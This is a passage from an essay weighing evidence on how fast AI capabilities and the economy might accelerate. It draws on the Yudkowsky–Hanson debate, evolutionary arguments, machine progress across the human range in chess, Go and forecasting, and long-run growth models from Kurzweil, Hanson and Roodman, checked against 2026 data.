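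In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued from this that AI might also go from weak to superhuman very suddenly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the debate. He also thought that the gap between an ordinary person and a genius is tiny compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and a person, so a machine that matched an ordinary person should soon surpass everyone. This second claim is easier to test, because machines have now gone from beginner to champion at several tasks.

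### From apes to spacecraft

The oldest known member of the human line lived about 7 million years ago and had a brain of around 360 cubic centimetres. The average today is 1,350, according to Barras (2024), although part of the increase comes from our larger bodies. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard takeoff*, put the human brain at three times the size of a typical primate's with the same body size.

The difference between what humans and chimpanzees can do is far greater than threefold, and no number of chimpanzees could design a spacecraft together. Yudkowsky suspected that general intelligence has a threshold, where adding one last component makes a system much more powerful. If so, AI developers might make an ordinary-looking improvement and get a far more capable system than they expected.

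He called the evidence "only a light suggestion", because several million years is long enough for many complex adaptations. Human abilities might come from all of these together rather than from a single decisive change. But human and chimpanzee brains have much the same anatomy, and sophisticated artefacts became common only in the past few tens of thousands of years.

Yudkowsky also expected sudden progress because an AI could work on its own design. He compared this to reinvesting interest. An investor who earns 10% a year and sets the interest aside has six times the original sum after 50 years, while one who reinvests it has 117 times. He thought self-improvement would probably either stall or accelerate enormously, since a moderate pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. This argument doesn't depend on human origins, so it could be right even if the comparison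 with apes is misleading.

Hanson doubted that a few key insights could achieve so much. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s invented the computer mouse and built early versions of hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart wanted to use better tools to make better tools, much as Yudkowsky's AI would. But the team never became unusually productive, and it broke up after he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that building powerful tools also takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

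### What evolution selected for

In an influential 2018 reply to Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that natural selection had hardly selected for technological ability. Making tools and passing on knowledge did little for a chimpanzee-like ape's survival, so simple changes that would have greatly improved these skills could go unused for millions of years. Once the skills began to matter, they improved quickly. AI developers select for usefulness from the start, so they should adopt such changes as they become available, and usefulness should rise fairly steadily.

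The steady progress Christiano expected would still be very fast by ordinary standards. He expected the world economy to double in four years before it ever doubled in one. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he also gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Yudkowsky replied that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years. Those genes helped our ancestors chip flint and outwit one another, but they also let people master nuclear physics and metallurgy, which no ancestor had needed. He concluded that there must be designs in which a small change adds many abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across one too.

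He added that an early version of a technology can contain nearly all of the final design yet have almost none of its effect. In a nuclear reactor, for example, each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, about one neutron in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations, but if each is 1.001 times as large, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold.

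In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo (2020) suggested how culture might have had such a threshold. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 10 people on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through 20, and at 99% through 100. The value of culture would therefore have risen steeply as copying became more accurate, even if evolution had been selecting for it all along. One reader objected that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a group could keep might still have grown gradually.

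Ngo also doubted that developers would avoid evolution's oversights. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers also train models on what they can measure and hope the resulting skills carry over to useful work, so they select for usefulness only indirectly. Ngo gave a 30% chance that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement.

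Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, defended Christiano in the comments on Ngo's post. He compared evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and improves suddenly because they already know the mathematics used in physics. Someone who studied algebra from the beginning would improve gradually. On this view, progress is steady if developers keep testing for usefulness, even if their methods are clumsy.

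So far, AI's measured abilities have improved roughly as Christiano expected. METR's time horizons, for example, have grown quickly but without a sudden leap. The effects of this progress have sometimes been much more abrupt, as in the wave of mathematical results in 2026. A model slightly too weak to prove a theorem gets no result, so steady improvement can produce a burst of results once models are strong enough. Yudkowsky was right, at least about mathematics, that smooth progress in a technology can have sudden consequences.

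### What culture changed

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that human origins provide no evidence about AI, because the jump in human abilities had a cause that AI development doesn't share. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so for most of history only genes carried improvements from one generation to the next.

Pope illustrated how much learning was lost when our ancestors could not pass it on. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, during which natural selection takes a single step. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, that is equivalent to about 120,000 adjustments per generation. Once our ancestors could pass on what they had learned, progress would have accelerated enormously without any sudden change in their brains.

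AI developers spend much of their computation on training a few large models, which start with a vast written record of human culture, rather than on raising millions of short-lived learners and discarding what they have learned. Pope therefore saw no billionfold gain still available to them. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, similarly called the difference between people and chimpanzees "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated", since a species can acquire symbolic language and cumulative technology only once.

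The history of the brain gives this explanation some support. Barras reports that human brains have recently shrunk by about 10%. Technology has kept advancing, so brain size cannot be driving it now.

The best answer to Pope is that AI systems still lose much of what they learn. An agent may learn a lot about a project in a week of work, but that knowledge usually doesn't become part of the model, and other copies don't automatically get it. Identical copies could in principle share a lesson exactly and at once, whereas people teach one another slowly and inaccurately. If developers found a reliable way to share lessons between copies, AI might see a jump in ability like the one culture gave humans.

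*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* describes culture as a second evolutionary search that ran on human brains and worked faster than genetic evolution. AI systems that do AI research might start another such search. Pope accepted that this could cause a very rapid takeoff, but considered it a different mechanism, which people should judge from evidence about AI. That seems right, because the human case shows that progress can jump when a faster way of accumulating improvements appears, but we can't infer from it whether automated research will be one. How often AI agents complete real research tasks is better evidence on that question than comparisons with apes.

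### Decades in chess and Go

Yudkowsky's claim about geniuses implies that AI should spend very little time at human level. Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates this with an imagined timetable in which AI matches a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030. If ordinary people and Einstein are almost equally intelligent, AI might match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein a day later, whereas people tend to expect it to reach Einstein's level in 2050.

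AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology to forecast AI, measured how long machines had actually taken.

| Task | Lower end of the human range | Upper end | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A beginner's rating, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Better than a beginner, by 1987 at the latest | Better than the top-ranked player, 2017 | Over 30 years |
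| ImageNet | Median of five untrained people, 2012 | One trained person, 2015 | 3 years |

Chess has the best scale for this purpose. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated 400 higher should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Beginners are rated about 800 and the highest rating a human has reached is 2,882, so in theory a beginner would score about one point in 160,000 games against a player with that rating.

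AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) ends the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2,902 and the top human, Garry Kasparov, 2,851. It doesn't use Deep Blue's 1997 victory, because winning one match does not prove that a player is stronger overall. The starting date is much less certain, because it comes from a graph in one of Hans Moravec's books and AI Impacts could not find out where he got the figure.

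If the figures are roughly right, progress didn't speed up or slow down much when programs reached human level. They gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range, and about 47 a year from 2006 to 2020.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the strength of early Go programs, which seldom played in tournaments and so had no ratings. AI finished crossing the human range in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. The crossing took at least 30 years, since it might have started well before 1987.

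These results contradict the claim that machines pass quickly from the level of ordinary people to that of the best. In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance. But he noted that language models had covered it in about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that they had arguably reached the bottom of the human range only in 2024.

### Why the human range might be so wide

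Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, so he looked for ways to reconcile it with the slow crossings. He started with an idea from Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, some of which impair the brain. People can therefore differ greatly in ability even if their brains share almost the same design, just as a car with a broken part may perform far worse than an otherwise identical car. A commenter in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* similarly argues that most people are well below the human peak because it is much easier to damage a brain than to improve one.

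Alexander thought this explained why people vary but not why the variation is so large compared with the gap between people and mice. He also considered whether people are bad at chess because their brains evolved for other things. He imagined a girl whose parents let her use her powerful gaming computer only for Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she has to build one out of blocks in the game, and it is extremely slow. An ordinary chess player may likewise use only a tiny part of the brain's power, while a grandmaster uses much more.

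This fits chess and mental arithmetic, but Alexander noted that it should not apply to driving, which relies on abilities the brain evolved to have. In 2017 self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. Waymo's cars have since become safer than the average driver in the cities where they operate, but the human range in driving did not turn out to be narrow.

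Another possibility was that machines are far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others, so their average stays within the human range for years. Alexander found it suspicious that the average would land there so often. But uneven ability has since become much easier to observe. At the start of 2026, the best models could solve competition mathematics problems but usually miscounted the blocks in a pile. A single score would place such a model among ordinary people, although no person has its combination of skills.

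Alexander thought the best explanation was that humans really are far beyond other animals. On an invented scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, a very dull person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. AI that gained a fixed number of points a year would spend most of its time within the human range. Brain sizes weakly support this explanation. In one sample of 46 men, the largest brain was 450 cubic centimetres bigger than the smallest, which was about 550 cubic centimetres bigger than a large chimpanzee's.

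If Alexander is right, AI improving at a constant speed would take a long time to get from ordinary to exceptional ability. But evolution would also have crossed an enormous distance in a few million years, apparently without a radically new kind of brain. That would suggest intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works, which was Yudkowsky's original worry.

### Have crossings become faster?

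In several recent cases, machines have crossed the human range in a year or less, compared with decades for chess and Go. But these times are measured from different starting levels, and changing the starting level also changes the older figures.

| Task | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Slightly better than the average player, 1984 | Best human, 2005 | 21 years |
| Go | Beating a child with a large head start, 1997 | Beating Lee Sedol, 2016 | 19 years |
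| Half-marathon | 2 hours 40 minutes, April 2025 | Faster than the world record, April 2026 | 1 year |
| Forecasting | Well behind professionals, spring 2025 | About level with them, spring 2026 | 1 year |
| BabyVision puzzles | Between three- and six-year-olds, January 2026 | Four points below adults, July 2026 | 6 months, not yet complete |

The first row uses figures from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Measuring from 1984, at a rating of 1,631, cuts the time for chess by more than half. The time for Go depends even more on the starting point. Alexander once wrote that Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to beating Lee Sedol in six months, which is true but ignores decades of earlier progress.

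The forecasting figures come from Metaculus, which regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Its usual head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August 2026, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier. A 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome 22% more probability than the bots did, while a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% more.

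This was fast progress against a high standard, since a team's combined forecast is usually better than most of its members' individual forecasts. But it covers only the last part of the human range. To know how long bots took to cross the whole range, we would also need to know when they first matched an untrained person.

ImageNet shows how much the crossing time depends on the definition of the human range. The "trained" person had practised on 500 images, which takes about a day at one a minute. A chess player with a day's practice is still a beginner, so computers would have crossed the human range in chess almost as soon as they could play if it were defined the same way. Nobody knows how long the ImageNet crossing took by the standard used for chess, because no one has spent years training to label its photographs.

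In mathematics, too, the time machines took to cross the human range depends on the starting point. It is about three years if measured from language models that could not reliably add, and more than 50 if measured from the theorem-proving programs of the early 1970s.

The date of a benchmark has a similar effect. People were playing chess long before computers existed, so chess records cover the whole crossing of the human range. ImageNet's contest began in 2010, only two years before the best program matched untrained people. Researchers now design most tests to be just beyond the best current models, and they lose interest when models reach the top scores. ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, because every leading model failed its games at launch. The rapid rise in scores since then measures progress on those games, rather than the time machines took to learn to explore unfamiliar situations.

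Even so, the resources behind AI now grow much more quickly, which is a good reason to think crossings really have become faster. When supercomputers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, computing power grew 20-million-fold in the 49 years machines took to cross the human range in chess. Effective compute for the largest AI models has recently grown 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate the same increase takes about seven years. This comparison is rough because chess programs also benefited from better software, and other skills may have wider or narrower human ranges.

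Mathematics comes closest to Yudkowsky's original picture. AI models went from gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad to disproving Erdős's unit distance conjecture in ten months. That is much faster than the decades chess and Go took, but far slower than the single day in Alexander's example.

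## Forecasts from the growth record of human history

Some forecasters look at how fast people have changed the world rather than how fast machines have improved. Hundreds of millions of years passed between the first brains and the first humans, about two million between the first humans and farming, and less than ten thousand between farming and industry. If the intervals keep shrinking, the next great change should come soon and unfold faster than the last, and AI is the obvious candidate for its cause. These forecasters fit a curve to several transitions, whereas Yudkowsky's argument relied only on the one from apes to people.

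### Kurzweil's milestones

The inventor Ray Kurzweil drew the best-known version in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. His chart runs from the origin of life, through events such as the Cambrian explosion and the beginning of farming, to the computer. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and the points fall close to a straight line. Kurzweil concluded that biology and technology form one accelerating process. He expected it to lead to a "singularity" around 2045, when technology would change too fast for people to follow.

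A chart that plots the gaps between historical milestones against how long ago they happened can show a straight line even if nothing is accelerating. Suppose someone picks events from 1 million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, so the points fall on a perfectly straight line. People tend to choose milestones in roughly this way because they know more about recent events. Someone who did the same in the year 1000 would have found history accelerating towards the year 1000.

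A critic in The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re* asked whether Kurzweil had picked points to fit the curve he wanted. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, the physicist Theodore Modis reduced the influence of any one person's choices by combining milestones from thirteen sources. But all the sources are recent, so they probably share the same bias. Modis also found that his milestones fitted an S-curve, on which change was fastest in about 1990 and has been slowing since. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, he argues that all natural growth that looks exponential eventually levels off like this.

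The milestones also can't be used to date the singularity. In 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the present in the Washington Monthly and found that the singularity should be imminent, not 40 years away. Kurzweil, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called this extension "utterly invalid" because a chart with two logarithmic scales cannot be extended forward in time. He was right, so his date has to come from other evidence, mainly the growth of computing power.

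### Hanson's growth modes

Economic output is a better measure, because nobody has to decide which events count as milestones. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) models total human economic output since 2 million BC. Most of Hanson's 54 data points came from the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so De Long started with population estimates and inferred output per person from how fast the population was growing.

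Hanson described this history as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. For each mode, he fitted the doubling time, the date it became dominant and how abruptly it took over. For comparison, he added an earlier mode based on the growth of the largest animal brains, although brain size is not economic output.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings it added |
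|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | Unknown | About 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 140 times | More than 9.2 by 2000 |

The economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. In his model, industry takes over from farming so gradually that the change was only half complete in 2020, and the doubling time was still falling towards 6.3 years.

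To forecast the speed of the next mode, Hanson assumed that growth would speed up by about as much as it had in one of the earlier transitions. The industrial doubling time is 6.3 years, or 329 weeks. Dividing it by 250 or 140, the sizes of two earlier speed-ups, gives a new doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.

To forecast the date, he assumed that each mode adds a similar number of doublings before the next takes over. Industry had already added more doublings than hunting or farming, so by that standard the next mode was due in 1976 or 1996. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode arrives in 2072. Another way of counting doublings gives dates from 2067 to 2120.

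The change would be abrupt. In Hanson's example, a new growth mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before 2040.

These figures depend heavily on how the model combines the growth modes. Hanson also tried a simpler model that just adds four modes, which puts the next doubling time anywhere from less than three weeks to four years. The simpler model did better when he tested both on data up to 1900. It predicted 35-fold economic growth in the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold.

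Hanson's popular account in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, starts from a doubling time of 15 years and a speed-up of 60 to 250 times, and gives the next doubling time as between a week and a month. Those inputs give three weeks to three months. The printed range fits a starting doubling time of about six years, as in his earlier model. With either starting point, three past speed-ups are too few for a precise forecast.

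The same article explains why AI might start a new mode. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so an innovation that improves only one industry can't speed up the whole economy very much. Machines that could replace human workers might speed it up much more, because factories could make them much faster than people can raise and educate children. Hanson expected these machines to run detailed copies of human brains, but the argument applies equally to other kinds of AI.

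### Roodman's accelerating economy

Hanson's model has long periods of steady growth with transitions between them. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, tried a single rule under which growth speeds up continually. Without its terms for depreciation and random shocks, the rule is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is world output, and s and B are constants that Roodman estimated from historical data. If B is zero, the economy grows at a steady rate. If B is above zero, it grows faster as it gets larger. The usual explanation is that any number of people can use an idea without using it up. A larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas, which make the economy larger still.

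Roodman's preferred estimate of B, from data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55. Doubling the economy makes it grow 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, so each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019. If that 19-year doubling were on the curve, the next would take 13 years, and the ones after it 9, 6 and 4. The whole infinite series of future doublings would take 41 years, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1, so output would become infinite in about 2060.

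Roodman's own median date, 2047, is earlier mainly because the economy has recently grown more slowly than the curve implies for its size, and his model assumes growth will return to the curve. The date also depends on the data he used.

| Data | Median date for infinite output or population |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BC (preferred) | 2047 |
| Output since 1 million BC, with a figure every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
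| Output since 1 million BC, with a figure every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| De Long's output figures, 10,000 BC to 2000 | 2022 |
| Population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output, which would break the laws of physics, as a sign that the model omits something that becomes important as growth speeds up, such as limited natural resources. When he added resources that production uses up, simulated output soared and then collapsed to zero. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It might grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

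The model also gives some strange results. When Roodman fitted it to output per person, the typical simulation reached infinity before 6600 BC. When he fitted it to total output since 1 million BC, it gave the early human economy only a 2% chance of ever taking off. He points out that this could be an observation selection effect, because there would be no economists to study growth if the economy hadn't taken off. But he also thinks the model is substantially incomplete.

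### Unreliable data and separate revolutions

For most of history, both models rely on figures that are little better than guesses. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) examines the population estimates in an influential 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as Garfinkel could tell, the figures for 10,000 to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Hanson and Roodman used largely the same estimates as Kremer.

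Garfinkel also fitted an equation like Roodman's to population figures up to 1700 and got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, so the figures are consistent with steady growth until 1700.

He thinks a one-off change around the industrial revolution explains the evidence at least as well as continual acceleration. Earlier farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles, sent messages no faster than a horse or ship could carry them, and did almost no organised research. If these limits all disappeared within a few centuries, growth could have moved from one steady rate to a higher one without any long-term tendency to accelerate.

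Paul Christiano replied that if the population grew fivefold from the year 0 to 1700, the same rate would imply growth of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000-fold, in the 10,000 years before the year 0. This is far more than the evidence allows, so growth must have been slower then. But if the population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is plausible. Christiano therefore accepted that an error in the estimate for the year 0 could remove the evidence of acceleration during the farming era.

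He still preferred continual acceleration because it is a simpler explanation than several separate modes and fits the more reliable figures since 1500. Garfinkel answered that a single transition lasting a few centuries would also look like acceleration in those figures.

Garfinkel's criticism weakens Roodman's smooth curve more than it weakens the general idea that growth might speed up again. Hanson's model already treats farming and industry as separate transitions, and it still predicts another. Roodman's curve reaches infinity with any exponent above zero, which includes most of the range Garfinkel found. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. Christiano summed up what history implies about a takeoff soon as "maybe, maybe not". This conclusion is weak, but it counts against simply assuming that future growth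 will resemble recent growth.

### Whether acceleration would last

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is a little over eight billion and its growth is slowing.

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) uses this failed forecast as a warning in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He is criticising the claim that AI's intelligence will explode, but his point also applies to economic growth. Many things grow rapidly for a while and then level off, so a forecaster needs a reason to expect acceleration to continue as well as evidence that it has happened.

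He also gives a reason to expect it to stop: good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, drug companies produced more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chips kept improving at their usual pace, but research on them became 18 times less productive, so companies had to put far more people and money into it.

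Roodman's paper offers a partial answer. Growth can accelerate even as new ideas get harder to find, if the growing economy pays for enough extra research. Using American data, he estimated that each doubling of technology cuts the new technology gained from a given research investment to an eighth. In his illustrative model, the economy could still explode unless each doubling cut that yield to less than 1/512.

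However, this model assumes that extra output keeps producing extra people, who do the research. That link weakened when richer families began having fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain why growth accelerated over 10,000 years but output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for the past 150 years. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the same theory implies that growth could accelerate again if extra output again led to more people.

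AI might restore the link, since a company can turn money into more AI researchers by buying more chips. This is probably the best reply to Thorstad, but it depends on AI being able to do most research work, and the growth record contains no evidence about whether it can.

### Growth in 2026

AI's abilities have advanced much faster than the economy, although some people think the economic gains have started. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as the economy entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. On this theory, companies first spend heavily on new equipment and ways of working, so measured productivity dips before it rises. Six leading AI firms committed to roughly $300 billion of capital spending in 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), a blog of the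 Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

Even the optimistic figures are small compared with the models' forecasts. According to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), American output per hour grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year since. Doubling the recent rate would raise it to 3.2%, less than one percentage point above the earlier average, while Hanson's new mode would require growth to become many times faster.

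Slow growth counts against Roodman's date of 2047. On his curve, the growth rate is 1 / (B × the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity). With B at 0.55 and 21 years left, the world economy should now be growing by nearly 9% a year, but it is growing by about 3%. Random shocks could explain a few bad years, but Roodman found that growth had been falling further behind the model's predictions since 1960.

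Hanson's preferred model has a similar problem. It implies that by 2020 the economy should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years, but the last doubling took 19. Because the industrial mode has not sped up as he expected, his estimate that the economy will double every one or two weeks in the next mode is even less reliable.

It is too early to tell whether AI will start a new growth mode, because a new mode begins as a tiny part of the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue of $100 billion in July was less than 0.1% of world output. If AI's contribution started at that size and doubled every year, it would take about seven years to reach 10% of the economy. It would hardly show in the growth figures for the first few years.

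Hanson also expected machines to have a limited effect on growth while many tasks still needed people. A machine that does half of a job makes the other half more valuable, but people can do only a limited amount of it. He expected growth to jump when machines could do nearly everything. Robots are not close to that, since they fail at most attempts to tie a rubbish bag.

Hanson's theory therefore fits the slow growth of 2026, but so does the view that no new growth mode is coming. The theory can be fairly tested once AI can do most paid work, including physical work, at a lower cost than people. If, a decade after that, the world economy still takes 15 or 20 years to double, his forecast will have failed.
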